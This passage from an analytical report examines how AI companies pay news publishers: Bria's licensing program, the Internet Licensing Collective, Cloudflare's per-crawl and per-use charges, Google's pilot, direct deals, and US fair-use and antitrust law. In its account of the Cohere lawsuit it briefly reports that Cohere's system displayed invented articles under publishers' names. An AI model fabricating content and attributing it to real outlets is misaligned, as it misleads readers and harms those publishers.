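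The two schemes' percentages also aren't comparable, because 1% of a large enough AI product's revenue would be worth more than half of Bria's. If a product earned $1 billion, 1% would be $10 million, or 20 times the publisher pool in the invented Bria example.

Unlike the Alliance, the Collective also acts as the licensor. Such organizations have a duty to distribute royalties fairly, transparently and accurately, according to the News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025). A publisher that disputed Bria's calculation would have to challenge a commercial partner, while a member of a collective could complain to an organization that is supposed to act for it.

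Members pay no dues to the Collective. John Boyden, its head of partnerships, compared its finances to those of ASCAP, a US music royalty society that covers its costs by keeping a percentage of the money it handles. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that publishers can join one month and leave the next, and can still make their own deals.

The Collective's support has grown, but it is hard to measure by how much. The RSL Collective (2025) counted more than 1,500 organizations and brands that endorsed its standard in December 2025. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, at the launch in November 2026, the Collective described itself as a group of more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Endorsing a free standard is a much smaller commitment than licensing an archive, and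 one company can own dozens of brands.

Yahoo's signature is progress, but it is weak evidence of whether other AI companies will pay. Yahoo was among the first supporters of the standard in September 2025, according to the RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025). It also publishes news and runs an AI search engine, so it has interests on both sides. A license with a large AI developer that had no earlier connection to the Collective would be stronger evidence of demand.

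### Charges per crawl and per use

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a site set a price of at least $0.001 a page and vary it by content. Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the publisher, but it doesn't disclose what share it keeps. Amazon lets sites on its CloudFront network charge in a similar way, with payment in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar.

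At Cloudflare's minimum price, a publisher earns $1,000 from a million paid fetches, before Cloudflare takes its share. The regional paper in the invented Bria example earned the same amount from 200 uses. A publisher can charge more than the minimum, but the crawler can then decline to pay. A crawler can also pay once, save a copy of the page, and use it in any number of answers. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named any crawlers that pay.

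Unlicensed copies also limit what publishers can charge. Exa, which sells web content to AI developers, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, the same as Cloudflare's minimum, according to *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026). If a newspaper charged one cent a page and Exa had already copied its articles, an AI company could get them from Exa for a tenth of the price.

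Crawlers can also disguise themselves as many separate readers by sending requests from different internet addresses. Pachal relays an account from Fiona Spooner, a managing director at the Financial Times, of a trial subscription that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 addresses.

TollBit, which was early to offer per-crawl charges, says its technology is on more than 7,000 publishers' sites. But by October 2026 the industry was moving toward payment by use, which pays a publisher only when its work contributes to an answer. Cloudflare introduced this option in July, with Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners, and moved it into beta in September. Cloudflare seems to have kept per-crawl charges too, since the Prebid guide still described them as a closed beta in November.

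Meanwhile, Cloudflare has tried to strengthen publishers' position. It planned to block AI training crawlers by default from pages with ads, starting on September 15 (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). In July, it opened a waiting list for a service that lets sites charge for pages, datasets and software tools (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). The service was in closed beta by October (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

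Paying publishers per use instead of per crawl could raise or lower their income. Pachal cites AirOps research, covering more than 548,000 pages, in which about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved made it into its final answers. If an AI company fetched 100 pages and paid only for the 15 it used, the price per use would have to be almost seven times the price per fetch to bring in the same amount. Reusing saved copies would raise income under per-use payment, since each new answer would earn a fee. Pachal argues that the 15% figure understates what pages contribute, because sources that an answer doesn't cite can still shape it.

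Payment by use is harder to check. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) explains that AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare then handles billing and payouts. If an AI company reported too few uses, a publisher's own logs wouldn't show it. Bria's software does the searching for Exchange customers, so it can log each retrieval itself without relying on customers for the basic count. Publishers still have to trust Bria.

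### Google's pilot and Microsoft's marketplace

Google's "AI contribution pilot" pays websites when their content contributes significantly to answers in the Gemini app or in Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is the closest large-scale precedent for Bria's approach because publishers opt in and the company that pays them also judges how much they contributed.

Participants see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but no explanation of how Google calculated it. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that one source called the program "quite black box" and that critics see it more as legal cover than as a meaningful payment. Google describes the program as an early-stage pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content. Publishers can leave at any time.

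Google pays for content that shapes an answer while its model is writing, but not for pages that only confirm facts or links it adds afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*). The Internet Licensing Collective may pay less for an article that an AI product uses only to check a fact (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

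Such checks are central to what Bria sells. For example, a bank's model might draft an answer about a new rule, and Bria might find a regional newspaper's article that confirms when the rule takes effect. The newspaper would get nothing under Google's rules and might get a reduced amount under the Collective's. Bria could reasonably pay it in full, because the bank bought Exchange to get that confirmation.

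Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace connects publishers with AI buyers, and Microsoft is testing payment based on use. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares the three companies' schemes and finds that they differ in pay, the control they give site owners, and reporting. No payout figures for Microsoft's marketplace seem to be public.

### Direct deals

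In a direct deal, the publisher keeps the whole fee and doesn't need attribution software. Meta signed seven such agreements in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News, USA Today and People Inc. Jonathan Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, called its agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Meta has since signed Condé Nast, according to Davies (2026) in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, disclosed the deal at an internal meeting, but the price is not public.

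David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Davies that good product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. This would help explain why a magazine company got a contract, and it gives a paper that covers county courts little reason to expect one.

New deals appear to be slowing. In October 2026 Pachal quoted a publishing executive who said that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped, and a media consultant who considered the market for deals with model developers effectively closed. The Condé Nast agreement shows that famous brands, at least, can still get deals. By October OpenAI had signed about 20 agreements with publishers, far fewer than the 2,200 organizations that can join Bria's program.

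Direct deals haven't protected publishers' web traffic either. Publishers with these deals initially received many more clicks from AI products than other publishers did, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), which draws on a report its author co-wrote for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. A fee can still make up for lost readers.

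### What publishers have received

The public figures mix three kinds of evidence: reported contract values, revenue in company accounts, and payments that recipients have described to journalists.

| Publisher | Who pays | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | Reported contract value |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Reported contract value |
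| People Inc. | Meta, Apple News and others | $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026 | Company revenue, only partly from AI |
| An early participant in Google's pilot | Google | More than $1 million a year | Reported payment |
| A later participant | Google | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far | Reported payment |
| Several smaller sites | Google | Less than $1,000 each over several months | Reported payment |

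News Corp's two contracts could together bring in around $100 million a year. People Inc.'s total covers "licensing and other" revenue. Meta and Apple News both contributed significantly to it, so the AI part is smaller than the total, but People Inc. hasn't said by how much.

Google's payments are the most useful guide for small publishers. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Google was paying about 100 publishers and that several small and midsize sites received payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a site with $400,000 a year in ad revenue would get less than $400. Sites about niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. Several larger publishers refused to join, hoping Google would make a better offer.

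These results don't predict what Bria will pay. Google has far more users, but it gives most of its answers away and sells ads around them. A bank might pay far more for one checked answer about a regulation than Google earns from a typical search. But Bria would need to charge much more per answer than Google earns to make up for answering far fewer questions.

Bria's own payments to image owners would be better evidence, but the company gave no total when it announced the news agreement. Bria also advertises percentages for its current artist program without saying what anyone has earned. According to Bria's *Artfair*, an artist submits work, Bria trains a model on the artist's style, and brands and agencies pay to use the model. "Founding Artists" receive 70% of the revenue, and later members receive 50%.

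With Artfair, Bria is willing to pay more than half to attract early suppliers, and it promises founding artists that their terms are "locked in for life". Alliance members get 50% no matter when they join, and neither Bria nor the Alliance has publicly made them a similar promise. Artfair also avoids most of the attribution problem because each model earns money for one artist, so Bria doesn't need to work out whose pictures influenced the result.

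So far there are only forecasts of what publishers will earn through the Internet Licensing Collective. On the day the collective launched, Mather Economics, a firm that analyzes publishing businesses, estimated that collective licensing could give publishers the equivalent of 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Mather based the estimate on the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on a model that uses scaling laws, formulas that relate the amount of training data to an AI system's performance. Because the model concerns training, the estimate may be of little use for pricing retrieval, and neither company is known to have agreed to pay such a rate. In April 2026 Boyden called AI licensing a "$100 billion opportunity" for publishers, which was also a forecast, from an organization that was recruiting them.

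### Are intermediaries becoming gatekeepers?

The first argument for intermediaries is that they reduce the cost of negotiating, which is also Coffey's main argument for the Alliance's template. Boyden argues the same for the Collective, with one agreement in place of 100,000, and the Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) extends the argument to songs and film clips. All three organizations benefit if publishers accept it, but the basic point is hard to dispute.

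The other benefit is access to the licensing market. Boyden says that pay from AI companies is "effectively zero" for the vast majority of publishers. Brookings largely agrees, describing local newspapers, ethnic media and non-English publishers as effectively absent from the market. An intermediary that pays such a paper $500 a year gives it licensing income that direct deals have not.

The Brookings Institution objects that the intermediaries could gain the kind of power over publishers that search engines and social networks once gained. It describes a "double bind" in which AI products take readers away from news sites, the sites turn to licensing to replace the lost income, and the licensing increasingly runs through the companies that took the readers. It names Google and Microsoft as companies that both take readers and act as licensing intermediaries. The two companies donate to Brookings,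 so the criticism doesn't serve its funders.

Brookings also warns that most of the startups depend on venture capital and that a large technology company could buy them. Brookings cites online advertising, where independent companies once connected publishers with advertisers and Google ended up with an illegal monopoly. It argues that early prices and commissions tend to last, so publishers that accept poor terms now may find them hard to change.

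These licenses aren't exclusive, so a publisher can join both Bria's program and the Collective, negotiate with Meta as well, and leave whichever pays badly. This protects publishers while several intermediaries compete. It would protect them much less if one intermediary attracted most of the buyers, because publishers that left it would have few other buyers.

Publishers can also own or govern the intermediary. Leeds describes the Internet Licensing Collective as the opposite of a "black-box payment experiment", with clear rules that content owners helped to write. As a nonprofit, it has no incentive to widen profit margins. But if every AI company licensed news through it, its rules would determine which publishers earned a living from AI, and large members might have more influence over those rules than small ones. Leeds told Digiday in 2025, while the payment rules were still in development,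 that Taylor Swift doesn't earn the same for each play as a garage band. That comparison suggests that a small publisher, such as a county weekly, might earn less per use than a large one.

Publishers could limit the power of any single intermediary by agreeing on common standards, which is the purpose of the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR). The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched it in February 2026. More than 40 members had recently joined by October, including the New York Times, the Atlantic and the Economist, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). Tobitt's publication, Press Gazette, is an associate member.

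The Reuters Institute notes that SPUR is working on shared technical standards and a licensing framework but isn't a collective. SPUR is also less hostile to intermediaries than Brookings is. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, a New York Times executive, said the aim was standards "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". Shared standards could make intermediaries easier to replace. If Bria, ProRata and the Collective all reported use in the same format, a publisher could see which of them paid more for similar work and switch more easily.

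Only parts of the criticism apply to Bria. Bria doesn't run a search engine or a public chatbot, so it isn't taking readers away from the papers it wants to license. But it is a startup that depends on investors, and a larger AI company could buy it, along with its publisher contracts and its records of which articles businesses use most. Publishers reviewing the full agreement should check whether Bria can transfer the license to a new owner and whether they could leave before the transfer took effect.

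## Must AI companies pay for retrieval, and may publishers bargain together?

No US court appears to have decided whether an AI company needs permission to retrieve news articles and write answers from them. Bria's customers pay partly for that permission. If retrieval turns out to be legal without a license, the permission will be worth much less, and Bria will have to charge less.

### Fair use and retrieval

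Fair use allows some copying without permission, such as quoting a book in a review. Courts weigh four factors, and no single one is decisive, according to Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*, a law firm's account of a recent case. Retrieval and training can look quite different under them:

| Factor | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Developers say the model studies articles to learn general patterns | The answer may tell readers what the article would have told them |
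| Nature of the original | News is largely factual, which helps the AI company | The same |
| Amount copied | Usually whole articles | Often whole articles in the data store, and passages in the model's input |
| Effect on the original's market | Disputed, and mostly indirect | The answer may replace a visit or a subscription |

Courts call a use "transformative" if it gives the copied work a new purpose or character, and they are more likely to find such a use fair.

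In the example of the bank and the new rule, the software makes one copy of the legal magazine's article when storing it and another when putting passages into the model's input. The answer may contain a third if it repeats the magazine's wording. A court could judge these copies differently. For example, it might allow an index that helps people find articles but forbid answers that people read instead of the articles.

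Copyright protects the way a journalist expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. Anyone can repeat the date a rule takes effect, even if they learned it from a magazine that loses a subscriber as a result. A publisher therefore has a stronger claim when an AI answer follows an article's wording and structure than when it repeats a single date. The publisher can also object to copies made before the answer, which usually contain its exact words.

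The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, said in a pre-publication version of a report in May 2025 that RAG is less likely to be transformative when the system summarizes or abridges the articles it retrieves than when it links to them. Judges can consider this view but don't have to follow it.

### The lawsuits over retrieval

The case closest to Bria's business is against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to other businesses. Fourteen publishers, including the Atlantic, the Guardian and McClatchy, sued it in New York in February 2025 for using their articles in training and in real time. Cohere asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It argued that many of its summaries put facts into new sentences and so copied little or nothing that copyright protects, according to *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on ChatGPT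 Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

That November, Judge Colleen McMahon rejected Cohere's motion, finding that the publishers had adequately alleged that Cohere's outputs were "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles, as Tobitt (2025) reports in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*. The publishers can therefore pursue their claim over "substitutive summaries", which replace the original article. They can also pursue trademark claims over invented articles that Cohere's system displayed under their names, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025).

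The ruling is encouraging for publishers, but McMahon had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, and did not decide whether Cohere's retrieval was fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that a revised schedule gives both sides until December 18, 2026 to ask for a ruling without a trial, so a decision on fair use is unlikely before 2027.

*Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists about six suits against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, as of June 2026. The plaintiffs include CNN, the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. In August Perplexity asked a New York judge to narrow CNN's suit, arguing that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts (Law360, *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). There seems to be no report of a ruling on that motion, or on fair use in any of the Perplexity cases.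 If the argument succeeded, publishers might sue the users instead. The user of a business product could be a bank, and the risk of being sued would make Bria's promise to cover legal costs more attractive to it.

The combined case against OpenAI and Microsoft is further along. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use and related claims without a trial. On November 6, he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including the Alliance's (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November.

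The news publishers argue that RAG has the same purpose as their articles, to deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI's supporters have concentrated on training. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in October the company published excerpts from 20 briefs defending training as fair use, including one from the US government.

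The Wikimedia Foundation told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. It also argued that scraping a page shouldn't count as a "use", which would make it harder for publishers to object to the first copy. Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that Wikimedia wants chatbots to follow the open license on Wikipedia's articles, which requires credit. Because Wikimedia has no licensing fees to protect, its view of retrieval is harder to dismiss as self-interest than the publishers' view.

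If Stein rules the way Wikimedia suggests, AI companies could train on news without paying but would need licenses to retrieve it. That would be good for Bria's program, which licenses retrieval.

### When lost license fees count as harm

Publishers can argue that unpaid retrieval harms them by depriving them of license fees. The main precedent is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which a scientist at the oil company Texaco photocopied eight journal articles. By then, companies could pay for such copies through the Copyright Clearance Center. A federal appeals court counted the lost fees as harm and ruled against Texaco. It said that lost fees count only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

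The usual objection is that this reasoning is circular. Cohere owed the publishers a fee only if its use wasn't fair, so a court can't use the missing fee to prove that the use wasn't fair. Otherwise, a newspaper could offer licenses for quotations in book reviews and then claim that every unlicensed reviewer had harmed it. The *Texaco* court partly answered this objection by reasoning that copying without payment is less fair when there is a convenient way to pay, even if the existence of a license doesn't by itself decide whether the use is fair.

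The same appeals court later narrowed the rule. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), which concerned a searchable database of library books, it held that lost fees count only when the use substitutes for the original. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), it ruled against a service that let business customers search television news and watch clips. The court took the service's success as evidence that customers would pay for this kind of access, and that Fox had therefore lost money.

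*TVEyes* is a helpful precedent for news publishers because it also involved companies paying to search the news. But TVEyes gave its customers the broadcasts, while an AI assistant usually writes new text. The publishers suing Cohere and OpenAI would still have to persuade the court that the assistants' answers replace their articles.

Courts in other AI cases have split over lost licensing fees. In 2025 a Delaware court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to train a legal search tool. The judge, Stephanos Bibas, had first left the question of market harm to a jury, but later concluded that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a license, so Bibas was counting only potential sales.

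That June, two California judges rejected the argument. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup held that copyright law didn't entitle authors to a market for licensing their books for training. In a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria considered the argument circular, but he took other kinds of market harm much more seriously. He wrote that Alsup "blew off the most important factor", as Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Courts Issue First Key Rulings on Fair Use Defense* recounts. Meta still won because the authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence.

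An appeals court upheld the decision against Ross on September 29, 2026. It was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The opinion's opening summary bases the ruling on Ross's "highly similar purpose" and its aim of competing directly with Thomson Reuters, and doesn't mention license fees.

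The ruling may help publishers whose articles compete with AI answers, but the facts were unusual. Ross's tool returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new. Jahner noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) that the summaries Ross copied were also less creative than most works in the larger AI cases. Critics of the decision include the Authors Alliance, which called it a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). *Texaco* and the two later decisions, not this ruling, bind the New York courts that are hearing the cases against Cohere and OpenAI.

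### What could the Bria agreement prove?

Outside parties in the OpenAI case disagree about whether a licensing market exists. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief for the publishers that "robust" markets for licensing AI training already exist. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) formally supports neither side but defends training as fair use. He argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licenses for access or to avoid lawsuits don't establish a broader market, and that licensing content "at internet scale" is impossible.

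The Bria agreement is some evidence against the claim about scale, because one template could cover as many as 2,200 publishers, including small ones that no AI company would approach separately. A court that doubted whether local papers could ever license retrieval might find this useful. The agreement covers retrieval for businesses, so it would be more relevant to the Cohere case than to a dispute over training.

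The Bria deal is much weaker evidence that anyone will pay, since no revenue or customers for its text product have been made public. News Corp's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are far better evidence of demand, although an AI company could argue that it signed them for access or archives, or to avoid a dispute with a powerful publisher. Cohere's sales could also be evidence of demand if the court followed the reasoning in *TVEyes*.

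Sag's point about avoiding lawsuits could also apply to Bria's indemnity. If customers buy mainly for the indemnity, their payments may reflect fear of litigation more than the value of the articles. This argument seems only partly persuasive, since any copyright license gives the buyer some protection from being sued. A court would need a way to distinguish a real market from a series of settlements.

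Even if the deal's revenue is never published, lawyers could obtain the contracts and accounts in a lawsuit and might still use the deal as evidence. But the figures might not help publishers, because if each had received $100, an AI company could argue that they had lost very little.

### The case against a duty to pay

Developers' best argument against paying for retrieval is probably that copyright doesn't cover facts. People have always read newspapers and told others what they learned, and a law that made them pay to do so would restrict public discussion. An assistant that takes one fact from each of five articles and explains how the facts fit together does something similar.

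Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* makes a related argument that AI summaries transform search itself, because people can compare sources and ask further questions. This is more convincing for an answer that draws on many sources than for one that condenses a single investigation, which may give the reader most of what the newspaper was selling.

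OpenAI also argues that its models rarely reproduce articles. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 833,000 chats. The figure helps OpenAI defend training more than retrieval, because a close summary can replace an article without repeating it word for word.

Scale is a serious problem for training, which can involve billions of pages whose owners are hard to find. It is less of a problem for retrieval, because an assistant can limit its search to a licensed collection, such as Factiva's or Bria's. But the assistant may then miss the best article on a subject because its publisher hasn't signed up.

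A duty to pay could also favor the largest AI companies, because a startup couldn't afford a contract like Meta's with News Corp. Bria's pricing partly avoids this problem because a small customer that asks few questions pays little. But if the most popular publishers sold only through large direct deals, small AI companies would still be at a disadvantage.

### Blocking, enforcement and the price of a license

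A company that doesn't care about the law or its reputation will compare the price of a license with the cost of getting the articles some other way. Most companies will also consider the risk of a lawsuit. Ignoring the extra value of a reliable supplier, the most that such a company would pay is roughly:

maximum price = cost of unlicensed access + (chance of losing in court × cost of losing)

Suppose an AI company wants a year's access to a group of newspapers, and losing a lawsuit over them would cost it $1 million. All the figures here are invented:

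| Invented case | Cost of unlicensed access | Chance of losing in court | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | 10% | $120,000 |
| Blocking makes copying harder | $60,000 | 10% | $160,000 |
| A court rules that similar retrieval needs a license | $20,000 | 60% | $620,000 |
| A court rules that similar retrieval is fair use | $20,000 | 0% | $20,000 |

A court ruling has a larger effect than blocking in this example, but blocking would matter most if retrieval were fair use. The company would then pay only to avoid the trouble of getting the articles itself. If blocking made copying impossible, the price could rise to as much as the articles were worth to the company.

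The possible damages in the OpenAI case are large enough to affect other companies' decisions. Rijo reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. The usual legal minimum is $750 per work, so the total would be at least $8.1 billion if they won on every one. It would be far lower if the court grouped articles, such as by treating each day's newspaper as one work.

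The Alliance has been trying to make unlicensed copying harder. On April 29, 2026, it wrote to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages AI companies use to train chatbots. Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of the archive, and the Alliance urged Common Crawl to honor requests to remove material from dozens of their websites, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

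Blocking a crawler doesn't remove the copies it has already made, so removal requests are a sensible next step. They probably help publishers raise the price of training licenses more than they help Bria's program, since many of the questions businesses ask about news depend on recent articles.

The Alliance's October letter to Meta could also affect licensing, because a platform that obtains rights to articles through its terms of use doesn't need to buy them. The Alliance's website has a resource center for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which, judging by its name, would restrict crawlers that hide their identity. Publishers can't easily block or charge a crawler they can't recognize, as the Financial Times found when one used 700,000 addresses.

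Blocking bots can also help publishers in court. In the OpenAI case, the news publishers deny that they gave an implied license, meaning permission inferred from their conduct. They cite their terms of use, their blocking of bots and the lawsuits as evidence that they objected. They also argue that copyright isn't an "opt out" system, so a small paper that never blocked anyone should have the same rights. If the court disagreed, publishers that left their sites open could be in a weaker position.

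Lawsuits and blocking raise the maximum an AI company might pay, but publishers may get much less than that. If 50 newspapers have similar reports, the company can go to the cheapest one first. That gives the papers a reason to bargain together.

### May publishers bargain together?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to fix prices, even if the prices seem reasonable. If 50 newspapers agreed not to license any article for less than $1 a use, they would probably be breaking the law. Showing that AI companies had been paying too little wouldn't be a defense.

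Some collective licenses are legal. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the television network CBS argued that the blanket licenses sold by the music royalty societies ASCAP and BMI were price fixing, because one fee covered songs by thousands of competing writers. The Supreme Court ruled that the licenses were not automatically illegal and sent the case back to a lower court to weigh their benefits and harms. The lower court upheld them.

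The Supreme Court gave weight to two features of the licenses. They offered immediate access to a huge collection, which no songwriter could sell alone, and they were non-exclusive, so CBS could negotiate directly with songwriters instead of going through ASCAP and BMI.

The Alliance's program is also non-exclusive, and publishers join voluntarily and sign separate contracts. These choices may be meant to reduce antitrust risk, though the Alliance doesn't appear to have said so. Separate contracts also mean the Alliance doesn't have to collect and distribute money.

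The comparison with music is inexact. The Alliance's template sets the same rate for every publisher. Competitors can agree on a price and then sign separate contracts, so signing separately wouldn't by itself make a price agreement legal. The freedom to make other deals is more important than the separate contracts. ASCAP and BMI also operate under court orders that limit their conduct and let a judge set fees when they can't agree with a customer, but the Alliance's program has no comparable supervision.

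The legal risk would be higher if members threatened to withhold their articles together. If the Alliance told a large AI company that all 2,200 members would refuse to deal unless it paid 50%, the company could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Bria agreed to the template because it wanted the content, and it can sell other material if publishers decline. Members don't have to join the program or hold out for a better price, which makes the program safer but also limits its bargaining power.

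For several years the Alliance supported the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have given publishers a temporary exemption from antitrust law so that they could negotiate together with the largest online platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither chamber of Congress passed the bill. It wouldn't have covered a deal with Bria, because it applied only to platforms that had at least 50 million US users and were owned by one of the world's largest technology companies.

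Denmark shows what publishers might gain from such an exemption. Almost the entire Danish news industry negotiates through one organization, DPCMO. By early 2026, it had interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets they show in results, although it was still arguing with Google over the final price. DPCMO also had a deal with ProRata for a chatbot that uses only licensed content.

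DPCMO had much less success with the major AI developers. Karen Rønde, its chief executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google did not dispute training on Danish articles but refused to pay for them. DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. Danish publishers had given up negotiating separately, and none had a deal with OpenAI, while many publishers elsewhere in Europe did. The legal right to bargain together gives publishers little leverage if the buyer believes it can use their articles for free.
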